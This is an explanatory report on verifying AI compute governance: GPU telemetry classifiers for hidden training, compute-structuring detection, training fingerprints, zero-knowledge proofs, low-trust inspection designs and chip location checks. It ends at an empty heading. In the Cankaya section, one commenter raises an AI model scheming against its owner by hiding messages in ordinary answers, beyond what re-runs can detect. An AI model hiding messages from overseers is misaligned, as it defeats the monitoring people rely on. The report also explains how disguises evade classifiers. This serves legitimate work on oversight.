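The classifier that Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari describe in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* uses nine readings that every recent Nvidia chip already provides: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the speeds of two internal clocks, and the data flowing to and from the rest of the computer. Taking these readings once a second doesn't measurably slow the chip. A more detailed monitoring method, which other researchers had used to identify types of inference, added 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time.

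Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a data centre chip newer than the H100. The runs took about 117 chip-hours in total. AI training accounted for 867 runs, including 421 that the researchers had disguised as something else. Another 352 were inference. The remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

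The classifier converts 30 seconds of readings at a time into 166 numbers, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether it followed a repeating pattern. It then applies a random forest, which is a collection of 400 decision trees. Each tree classifies the readings using a series of yes-or-no tests on the numbers, such as whether memory use rose by more than a certain amount. The trees differ because each is built from a different random sample of the examples. The forest combines their results into a probability that the chip is training a model.

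In the version meant for practical use, one forest classifies jobs as AI or non-AI, and a second classifies the AI jobs as training or inference. The second forest ignores absolute levels of power and memory use, because it might otherwise learn only which chips run hot or which models are large.

The classifier was 98.2% accurate, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false positive rate of 3.06%. It also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When trained on any eight of the chip models, it was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. Training on only one chip model was often not enough, which fits the earlier finding that a cryptocurrency-mining detector fitted to one processor was useless on another.

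### Why training looks different

Training takes three times as many operations per token as inference because it also corrects the model's weights. Both pass the token through the model's layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by its weights. In training, the program then works backwards through the layers to trace the error in its prediction, doing two more multiplications of about the same size at each layer. One calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. The other calculates how much the layer's inputs contributed, which the program needs to correct the previous layer.

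Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference because it requires about three times as much arithmetic. Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can remove this extra energy use, because training requires computing corrections to the model's weights.

Training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference, but this difference is of limited help to a regulator because chip readings show power and time, not tokens. A regulator who knows only the energy used can't tell training on one million tokens from inference on three million. The ratio also varies, because when a model generates an answer one token at a time, the chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

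Other simple measures have a similar weakness. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on one type of H100 and measured the ratio of arithmetic to data moved through memory. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio was within the range they had measured for training.

The pattern over time is more distinctive, because a training program repeatedly updates its weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current in an H200 chip's power cable ten million times a second and found that the update was the easiest part to recognise. During an update, the chip mostly moves data in and out of memory and does little arithmetic, so its power draw briefly drops. Inference has no such step. Given five seconds of measurements, their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models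 it had not been trained on.

### What the 98.2% covers

Rahman and Tajdari's main result, an accuracy of 98.2%, covers both disguised and undisguised runs. Their abstract correctly gives it as the accuracy on the whole collection of runs, but the body of the paper presents it as a baseline without disguises. According to a footnote, the figure comes from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs. Only 983 runs were undisguised, so at least 413 of the 1,396 must have been disguised.

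This doesn't mean that the classifier will catch 98% of people who hide their training. It had learned from other runs with the same disguises, which a real violator would try to avoid using. Against kinds of disguise that were absent from its examples, its average accuracy was 95.2%, or 92.2% with the hardest ones included. (Gargiulo and Kulp mistakenly give 98.2% as this average.)

The false positive rate, 3.06%, is easier to interpret. Only a job that isn't training can be a false positive, and all the disguised jobs were training, so the rate measures how often undisguised jobs of other kinds were mistaken for training.

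Disguising training also slows it down, by between 28% and 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. At 69%, a violator would need more than three times as many chips to finish on time. A government might pay for those chips to get a model it badly wanted, but few companies could afford them for a very large run.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a cloud company runs the classifier on 100,000 jobs, of which one in a thousand is a forbidden training run, and that for the moment none of the others is training. With the published error rates,

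precision = (0.001 × 0.989) / (0.001 × 0.989 + 0.999 × 0.0306) ≈ 3.1%.

The classifier flags 99 of the 100 violations and about 3,060 permitted jobs. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4%, but most of their runs were training, which would not be true of jobs in an ordinary data centre.

The 3% figure is still too high, because the classifier detects training and most training is lawful. If 10,000 of the 100,000 jobs are lawful training runs, the classifier will correctly flag about 9,890 of them as training. The total number of flags then rises to about 12,700, of which fewer than 1% concern a violation. Improving the classifier would not solve this, because even a perfect one would flag all 10,000 lawful runs along with the 100 forbidden ones.

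A flag can therefore only start an inquiry, and the next step is to check whether the customer has declared the training or has a licence for it. If all the lawful developers have declared their runs, the company can set aside the flags on those runs. That leaves about 2,850 flags, of which 3.5% are violations.

Checking only large customers helps much more. Suppose 200 customers rent enough chips for a very large training run but say they are doing something else, and ten of them are lying. Checking each customer once would on average catch 9.9 of the liars and wrongly flag 5.8 of the 190 honest customers, a precision of 63%. An investigator could reasonably telephone all of the roughly sixteen customers flagged.

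Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high in practice, given what could happen to a customer whom a cloud company wrongly reported. That warning is convincing if the company sends every flag to the authorities, but much less so if it only asks the flagged customer for an explanation.

### Whether more readings help

A 30-day job contains 86,400 half-minute stretches, so a regulator doesn't have to rely on just one. If the classifier's mistakes were independent, it would flag about 2,600 stretches of a job that wasn't training and 85,500 stretches of a training run. A cut-off between those numbers would separate the two almost perfectly, much as Apple's threshold of 30 matches was supposed to protect innocent users.

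A lawful program that looks suspicious once will probably do so again, as Rahman and Tajdari's results suggest. When they lengthened the stretches of readings from 15 seconds to two minutes, accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0%. If the mistakes occurred at random moments, eight times as much data should have removed nearly all of them. Most of the remaining mistakes therefore seem to come from particular jobs.

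Repeated readings help less when more of the mistakes are permanent. If 3.06% of innocent jobs always look like training, watching for a month is no better than watching for half a minute, and precision in the first example stays at 3%. If only a tenth of the mistakes are permanent and repetition removes the others, the false positive rate falls to about 0.3% and precision rises to 24%. Nobody has measured what share of the mistakes is permanent in a working data centre.

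The published false positive rate might also be wrong for real customers. Rahman and Tajdari ran every job themselves, on at most eight chips at once, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands. They acknowledge they didn't test inference services with many simultaneous users, which is a serious gap because such services are among the most common lawful uses of AI chips.

Better reference data would help. Gargiulo and Kulp have published all 1,610 of their recordings, and Rahman and Tajdari have released the code for their test jobs. But researchers still lack a large collection of readings from full-size clusters, with reliable labels for what each job was. Independent researchers can label their own jobs but can't afford clusters that large, and the AI companies that have them have little reason to publish the labels.

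Publicly funded computing centres could provide both. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, for example, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips, and researchers have used it to train an openly published language model. Researchers could use its readings to measure how often a classifier makes mistakes on real work at that scale. But violators could use a public collection of readings to test their disguises. The organisations that volunteer data would also tend to be those that worry regulators least, so their data might not resemble a violator's.

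### Runs split between providers

A developer could try to stay below a threshold by dividing one training run among several accounts or cloud companies. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to splitting a bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid a reporting limit. It proposes a remedy also taken from banking, in which cloud companies would identify their customers and report large jobs to a central body, which would add up each customer's total.

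Seferis and Fist's method first checks three things about every job: the total number of operations, the number per second, and how fast the machines can exchange data. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. They set the limit on total operations low so that even a hundredth of a forbidden run would show up. If the law's threshold is 10^26 operations, they suggest recording jobs of 10^24 or more.

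The central body then combines a customer's suspicious jobs, whether they follow one another or run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. It orders an inspection if their total computation exceeds the legal threshold or their combined speed exceeds a set limit. Seferis and Fist would set the speed limit so that training a leading model below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, that limit would equal about 2,600 H100s working continuously.

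The strongest part of the argument is that disguises can add activity to a job but can't reduce the computation that training needs. A method that counts operations is therefore much harder to fool than one that looks for patterns. However, it can't distinguish training from any other job that uses as much computation. A popular chatbot runs on far more than 2,600 chips all year, so it would always qualify for inspection.

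Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because they expect them to affect only a few companies and consider a missed training run much worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for a threshold of 10^26. A much lower threshold would lead to many more inspections, and the central body would need something like Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to decide which to do first.

The method also depends on knowing who the customers are. If one developer rents chips through five seemingly unrelated companies, the central body will add up five separate totals. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the checks that banks make on risky clients, which include finding out who ultimately owns a company. They also argue that splitting the work across providers is impractical at the largest scale. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so a developer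 facing a threshold just above today's models would have to find more than ten large providers. But a developer who wanted to exceed the threshold only slightly would need just two.

Seferis and Fist have not tested their method on real customers, so it has no measured error rates. The method also requires governments to cooperate, because a cloud company in a country outside the scheme would report nothing. They say one technical development, training spread over sites that exchange almost no data, would defeat it.

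### Who controls the readings

A cloud customer usually can't alter the readings that the cloud company takes, but the owner of a data centre can, because the owner controls the software that collects them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume tamper-proof readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) say in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that today's chips largely lack these.

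The sensor that Gargiulo and Kulp clamped around a power cable avoids this problem because the inspector could own it. The owner of the chips would then have to change the computation itself to change the measurements. But inspectors would need access to the building and would probably have to guard their equipment. The experiment also used only one chip, so it is unclear how well the method would work across a whole data centre.

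### What the readings reveal

Telemetry contains no text, pictures or computer code, which makes it far less intrusive than scanning messages. It can still reveal business secrets, such as when a company begins a large training run, how long the run lasts and how much memory the model needs. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy from similar readings. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI and compete with their own customers, so they have a reason to misuse this information.

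Finer measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical signals from chips to reconstruct a model's structure and weights. Others recovered text that users had typed by observing which parts of a model became active. Nobody appears to have done this with nine readings a second, but an inspector's sensor taking ten million measurements a second might make it possible.

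Measuring less often would reduce the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well when they cut the number of measurements by a factor of 256, to about 39,000 a second. A regulator could build that limit into the sensor, so that later officials could not collect finer data without replacing the hardware. It is still unclear how much an expert could learn about a model at the lower rate.

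Monitoring a few hundred customers with thousands of chips each would not be pervasive surveillance, even without prior suspicion. Running the same classifier on every cloud account would come much closer, and would take little extra work because the readings already exist, as they did in Sacramento. A size limit written into the law would be the main protection against this expansion.

### What American law would allow

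The Fourth Amendment probably wouldn't prevent the US government from collecting basic usage figures. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 1979 the Supreme Court applied this to the telephone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business. Lu argues that records of rented computing power are similar, but thinks encrypted training data is different because the customer has taken steps to keep it private and the cloud company has promised not to look. Courts have not yet settled that question.

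Telemetry falls between the two. It is a by-product of running the machine, like a billing record, but it also shows something of what happens inside. For that reason, the court in the Naperville case treated collecting 15-minute electricity readings as a search. That case concerned homes, however, and an AI company has more choice of cloud provider than a household has of electricity supplier.

The Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict a private company that searches for its own reasons, but it does apply if the company acts as an agent of the government. American courts have mostly accepted voluntary scanning for child abuse images, because the law requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to look for it. Lu warns that a duty to examine customers' data could turn cloud companies into government agents. A law ordering them to run a workload classifier would raise the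 same problem, although the government could argue that the readings are unprotected business records.

Appeals courts also disagree about whether officers need a warrant to open a file that only software has flagged. If a warrant is required, officers would need one to open a customer's data after an automatic flag that no employee had reviewed. Requiring one would be sensible for workload classifiers in any case, because many of their flags would be wrong.

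The First Amendment limits what the government can force a company to say. The government may usually require businesses to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and not too burdensome to provide, and Lu expects this to cover how many chips a customer used and for how long. The 2024 proposal also required reports about models that could help with cyberattacks. To comply, a cloud company might have to judge what a customer's model could do, and Lu argues that courts would examine a duty to report such judgements much more strictly.

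She also argues that making companies build a way into encrypted data would be unconstitutional, because it would force them to write code that contradicts their promises to customers. This argument is less certain, since many courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. The FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone raised the same issue, but the FBI got in by other means before the courts could resolve it.

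A classifier's result is harder to treat as a fact than a record that a customer used 5,000 chips for 60 days, because "this customer was probably training a model" is an inference with a known error rate. The government could avoid the problem by collecting the readings and running the classifier itself, but it would then hold detailed data about many innocent customers. Heim and colleagues suggest that companies report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This is better for privacy, but it requires companies to make the kind of judgement about customers that is most open to challenge under the First Amendment.

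## Proving what was computed without showing it

A workload classifier can flag a chip that is probably training a model, but it can't show whether the training is lawful. The owner could prove this by giving an inspector the model, the data and the code, but these are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Researchers have looked for ways to prove that a computation followed the rules without showing the inspector the computation.

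Much of this work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model. Shavit's scheme resembles nuclear inspections. Inspectors would check a few randomly chosen machines against records the owner has to keep, rather than watch every machine all the time.

### Fingerprints of a model in training

A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so developers spread its weights over many chips. Under Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the weights it holds to the owner's storage. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy and store that hash where the owner cannot alter it. As with the root hash of Apple's list, any change to the contents would change the hash, so it serves as a fingerprint.

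For every training run, the owner must also keep a record of the settings, the data in the order the program used them, and copies of the whole model from various points during training. When an inspector finds a fingerprint on a chip, the owner must produce the record that explains it. The starting values, settings and data almost entirely determine a model's weights, and a different run would practically never produce the same weights by accident.

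Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so the inspector repeats only a few short stretches. Say the record contains the weights W₁ and, some steps later, W₂. The re-run starts from W₁, uses the recorded data and arrives at W₂′. The record passes if

‖W₂ − W₂′‖ < ε,

meaning that the distance between the recorded and the recomputed weights is below a small tolerance ε. The test allows for some difference because small errors in the hardware's arithmetic make even identical runs drift apart.

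At first the inspector receives only hashes of the record. The re-run happens on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. The owner loads the real data onto it, and the cluster checks them against the hashes. It then repeats the chosen stretches of the run, tests whether the run obeyed the rule, and releases only the result. The rule could concern how many FLOP the run used, the kind of data, the training method or the finished model's score on an agreed test. This would have suited Biden's order, whose threshold depended on whether the data were biological.

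### Checking 300 chips instead of all of them

Suppose 1% of an owner's chips hold a fingerprint from a forbidden training run. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being one of them. The chance that 300 random checks find at least one is therefore

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

The total number of chips hardly affects this result. Three hundred checks work about as well for three million chips as for 30,000. The owner also cannot know beforehand which chips the inspector will choose, so sampling can replace constant watching.

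Shavit's calculation also allows for chips that took part in the run but have not yet stored a fingerprint. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, a chip that trains for 30 days stores at least one with probability 1 − e^(−3), or about 95%. If the forbidden part of a run occupies a share q of the owner's chips, the number of inspections needed over the length of the run, for a detection probability p, is

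s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − 0.95q).

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and the legal limit is 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, a little above California's threshold. A fingerprint from before the run crosses the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there, so Shavit calculates the odds for a run that reaches twice the limit. At the chip's full speed of about 10^15 FLOP a second, the second half of that run would occupy about 4,000 of the owner's chips for a year, so q is about 4%. Inspectors would need to check about 60 chips that year for a 90% chance of catching the run. Real runs use chips less efficiently, so they need more of them and are easier to catch.

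A lower limit requires far more checks. Under the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the forbidden half would need only about 32 of the 100,000 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 7,600 a year. Shavit also estimates that catching runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 checks a year, assuming ten million chips that are each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did a thousand checks a year, 232 inspectors would be enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021.

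The same arithmetic applies to false accusations. If an honest owner cannot explain one fingerprint in a thousand, perhaps because of a lost file or a hardware fault, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one unexplained fingerprint. A mismatch should therefore lead to questions before penalties. Honest owners also carry much of the burden. They have to keep records of even small runs, because a fingerprint alone does not show how large a run was.

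### What the scheme still lacks

An owner might invent a false record that passes the re-run test. Researchers have already fooled an early version of the test, and nobody has a provably secure version. Shavit would make forgery harder by having owners commit to their data before a run starts and by keeping some of the inspectors' tests secret. Forgery might be too expensive for a company, but a government might pay twice the cost of a run to hide it.

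The owner also has unlimited physical access to the chips and could tamper with the fingerprinting. Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector would notice. Shavit cites Nvidia's mining limiter as a precedent for firmware that owners cannot replace. This precedent is discouraging because Nvidia itself released a driver without the limit.

Nobody appears to have built the whole scheme, but some of its parts exist. Baker and colleagues report that Nvidia, Huawei and others have built or announced Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets several parties run an agreed program on data they keep secret from each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially. Open-source software can also produce certificates linking a model to the code and data behind it. Baker and colleagues doubt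 that today's chips are secure enough for a rival government to trust such certificates.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Shavit's re-run requires a cluster that both sides trust. A zero-knowledge proof could remove that requirement, because it shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. An owner could prove that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP without showing anyone the weights or the data.

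In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, described how this might work for a large model. Before training, the owner publishes a single code:

H( H(specification) ‖ root(data) ‖ root(W₀) )

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins codes together, and W₀ is the starting weights. The specification, which stays private, lists every operation in a training step. To compute a root, the owner hashes each piece of data, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one code is left. The owner can later prove that a particular piece was included by revealing the hashes that connect it to the root, about 30 for a billion pieces.

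During training, the chips also hash some of their intermediate results and publish the codes. Devices on the cables between machines hash the traffic, so that the owner cannot make up a run that never took place. The owner then has to provide proofs at several points:

- At the start, an auditor picks random examples from the committed data. The owner performs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification.
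- During the run, the auditor can pick any step and ask for a proof of some part of it.
- Each of these proofs includes a running total, F(t) = F(t − 1) + the FLOP in step t, and shows that F(t) is still within the limit. An owner who had gone over the limit could not produce a valid proof.

The running total could also count tokens or chip-hours. Other proofs could show that a run included no reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or that a public classifier would flag less than a set share of the data. Somebody must first write each rule as a calculation, which is difficult for a ban defined by capability, such as Sanders and Casar's.

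Most of the work in training is multiplying large tables of numbers. A well-known shortcut can check whether C = AB: the checker picks a random column of numbers r and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less arithmetic than repeating the multiplication. But the shortcut fails on AI chips because they round their results. Rounding makes the order of operations matter, so an honest owner could fail the test. In a common 32-bit format, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1.

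Earlier systems converted the model to exact arithmetic to avoid rounding, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one the chip had performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose keeping the chip's arithmetic and checking 4,605 random entries in each table. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^4605, or about 10^(−20). If 0.1% are wrong, it rises to about 1%.

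### What the proofs cost

The table compares three working systems with the new proposal, whose figure is an estimate.

| System | What it proves | Weights in the model | Time for one proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | One run of a finished model | 81 million | About 1 hour |
| zkLLM | One pass of text through a finished model | 13 billion | 13 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a limited kind of fine-tuning | 13 billion | 4 minutes |
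| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | One full training step | 405 billion | 7 hours on 1,024 chips |

The zkLLM figure is for about 2,000 tokens on a single A100, the AI chip that preceded the H100. Without the proof, the chip could process them in about a third of a second, so proving takes over 2,000 times as long. For training, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that proofs would multiply the computation required by about 500,000.

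Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reduce the cost mainly by proving small samples. They estimate that proving one full step would cost $14,000. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps of a roughly $100 million training run would cost $1.4 billion. Combining proofs of ten full steps with 10,600 smaller checks would cost about $326,000.

Training itself would become 2% to 10% more expensive. Most of the increase comes from making the chips produce exactly the same result every time, which slowed a test on eight H100s by between 1.6% and 8.2%. The test used a model with seven billion weights and the easiest way of dividing it among chips. Another common way of dividing a model currently slows communication between chips by at least 64% when results must be repeatable, so the estimate for large models depends on software that nobody has written yet.

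The proposal lists thirteen open problems and allows about 36 months to build a working prototype, which looks optimistic. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the training step that calculates corrections to the weights, for a whole language model in the chip's own arithmetic. The next goal is a model with only a million weights, and failure there would mean redesigning the system. The proposal also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, and models that use only some of their weights for each token, all of which are increasingly important in the largest training runs.

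Hardware faults could cause false alarms here too. Chips make silent errors, perhaps 100 to 1,000 in a run of this size, and a single error looks exactly like deliberate tampering.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues would not rely on one method. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
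|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed logs of what each chip did | Skilled attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar measurements, along with partial re-runs | Small violations fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who report violations | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
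| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that depend on people could start soonest. The technical ones need years of work, and replacing four million insecure chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Staff could also expose attempts to defeat the technical layers, because tampering with chips requires engineers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, but the number of people involved may fall as AI takes over more of the work.

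Adding layers also adds false alarms. If each of the six layers had a 1% false alarm rate, independent of the others, about 6% of honest owners would face at least one false alarm. Requiring alarms from at least two layers before accusing an owner would reduce the share of honest owners accused to about 0.15%, but would let more violators escape.

The layers differ greatly in how much they intrude on people outside the AI industry. A whistleblower programme needs no access to users' data, whereas intelligence agencies may intercept communications. Baker and colleagues advise against developing better lie detectors for the interviews, because governments could abuse them.

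### A design for governments that distrust each other

Evidence from a chip that one government trusts may not convince its rival. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an AI safety organisation), Cankaya tries to design a system that doesn't need a chip both sides trust. The monitoring equipment should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

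The inspector would install taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each tap hashes the traffic and sends out only the hashes, while the owner stores the traffic itself. A glass splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends, so the owner can confirm that it contains no secrets.

Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes at random. The owner loads the matching traffic into a sealed room in the data centre. The room contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each set repeats the computation and checks it against the rules. A result leaves the room only if the sets agree.

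Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. Cankaya calculates that, at zkLLM's measured speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day for a company that answers users' requests on 200,000 chips, using models with 13 billion weights. If all of them passed, the inspector could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. Slow proofs may therefore be good enough for inference well before they are practical for training.

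Some of the rules Cankaya has in mind concern how people use AI, such as a ban on using it for fraud. AI programs in the sealed room would judge whether a user's request and the answer broke such a rule. In the comments on the web version of Cankaya's draft, one reader expects these programs to raise so many false alarms that a cheating government could persuade inspectors to ignore the alarms. Another points out that a cheater could go unnoticed despite the random checks by keeping violations rare enough to blend in with the usual errors.

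Cankaya's draft acknowledges that a failed check could mean cheating, a cosmic ray or a software fault, and says the two sides should agree beforehand on how to investigate. But it does not describe the procedure, and no procedure can make an unreliable detector accurate. The objection is strongest for vague rules about use and much weaker for a rule such as "run only approved models", because a re-run can show whether the output came from the declared model.

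Information could also get past the taps. One commenter asked whether the design would require a ban on training across several data centres, since data on the links between them might reach unmonitored machines. Cankaya agreed that these links are hard to secure and suggested tapping a random selection of them. Radio signals and power lines could also carry data out. Cankaya hopes to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits a second. At a thousand bits a second, leaking a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, though a password would take less than a second.

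Another commenter raised the case of an AI model that schemes against its owner and hides messages in its ordinary answers. A re-run would not reveal this, because the model did produce those answers.

The design also carries a much greater risk of mission creep than a proof about FLOP. Owners would have to store users' conversations or be able to recreate them, and inspectors could search old records with new software. Later officials could therefore look for things that nobody had agreed to when the users wrote their messages. Cankaya presents this flexibility as an advantage because treaty rules may change. The owner's computers in the sealed room could block a search the owner opposed, but not one that both governments wanted.

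### Machines that nobody declared

A proof can show that declared work was lawful, but it reveals nothing about machines the inspector doesn't know about. If an owner has 100,000 chips and leaves the 1,000 that do the forbidden training off the list, inspecting the other 99,000 will find nothing. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the route least likely to be detected. So if inspectors would catch 99% of violations on declared chips but only 20% of those in hidden data centres, the whole system would catch about 20%.

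Shavit deliberately leaves out personal computers, because enforcing rules there would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers". This protects privacy, but someone who illegally trained a large model elsewhere could copy it to personal computers and run it unnoticed.

Some data centre chips would be exempt as well, because these chips also run climate models and other scientific programs, and Shavit knows of no simple way for the firmware to recognise such programs. Owners could therefore leave some chips unmonitored, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

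For everything else, inspectors need a complete list of chips and their owners. Shavit proposes starting the list at the factories, since fewer than two dozen in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by then, and governments may be unable to find many of them. A commenter told Cankaya that the design would fail without chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed, but called this more a political problem than a technical one and left it out of the design.

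## Chips that report where they are

Inspectors need a list of chips, and location checks could supply part of it. The US Congress is close to requiring these checks for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would make exporters verify that advanced AI chips have not gone to countries such as China. The act is meant to stop smuggling, not forbidden computations, but with further changes the same technology could measure how much a chip computes or switch the chip off.

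### The bill's progress

Smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight representatives introduced it in the House on 15 May. The bill would require chipmakers to include technology that verifies a chip's location (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025).

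The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026, and Rehman (2026) compares the two texts in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have a year, rather than 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, and could accept on-site audits instead of electronic tracking. The department would then study stronger mechanisms, which might not become mandatory until four years after the law took effect. Rehman objects to requiring only "periodic" audits, because owners who know when auditors are coming can prepare for them.

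That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account in November. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", but had put nothing in writing. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

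The story depends on Foster's word, but it is plausible. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia had already acknowledged that a system for sending "limited telemetry", including location, was technically feasible. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software. Such tracking is therefore hard to dismiss as infeasible, but nobody has tried it against determined smugglers on a large scale.

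In July 2026 lawmakers moved to put the bill and two other chip measures into the annual defence authorisation act. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence act every year for more than half a century, so the bill has a good chance of passing this way. This route also leaves less room for debate, as the R Street Institute complains in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026).

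Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the plan on 3 December and was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the final text could appear within days. The Chip Security Act will not become law until both houses pass it and the president signs it.

### Measuring distance with a signal

Most supporters favour a method that relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes trusted "landmark servers" at known places, which send signals to a chip and time the replies.

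The landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the signature. The landmark stops the clock and uses a matching public key to confirm which chip signed. Because the number is random, the owner cannot prepare the reply in advance.

If the round trip takes t seconds and c is the speed of light, the distance d between chip and landmark obeys

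d ≤ ct / 2.

For a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds,

d ≤ 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,500 km.

Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. This lower figure is reliable only if the signal could not have gone by radio, which travels through air at almost the full speed of light.

An owner can delay a chip's reply, but nobody can make it arrive sooner than light allows. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one may come from a nearby chip whose owner delayed it. This suits export controls, because a smuggler needs a distant chip to look near. It would not suit a rule that chips must stay far apart, such as one meant to stop their owner from combining them in one training run.

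Suppose a company in Kuala Lumpur buys chips, and a landmark in Singapore, about 300 km away, gets a reply from one of them in 5 milliseconds. That chip must be within 750 km of Singapore, so it can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away. A reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. But a landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to rule out China, because the border is only about 140 km away, and computing the signature alone could take that long.

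Supporters cite much finer accuracy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles, and the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* gives about 50. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates a best case of about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

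Estimates this precise generally combine delays from several landmarks with assumptions about how fast real networks carry signals. They can work well when the owner is honest, but a dishonest owner could shift the estimate by adding delays. The only certainty is that signals can't travel faster than light, so proving with one landmark that a chip is within 50 miles would require a reply within about half a millisecond.

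The system itself would be cheap. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Investigating the chips that fail the location check could easily cost more.

### What a failed check is worth

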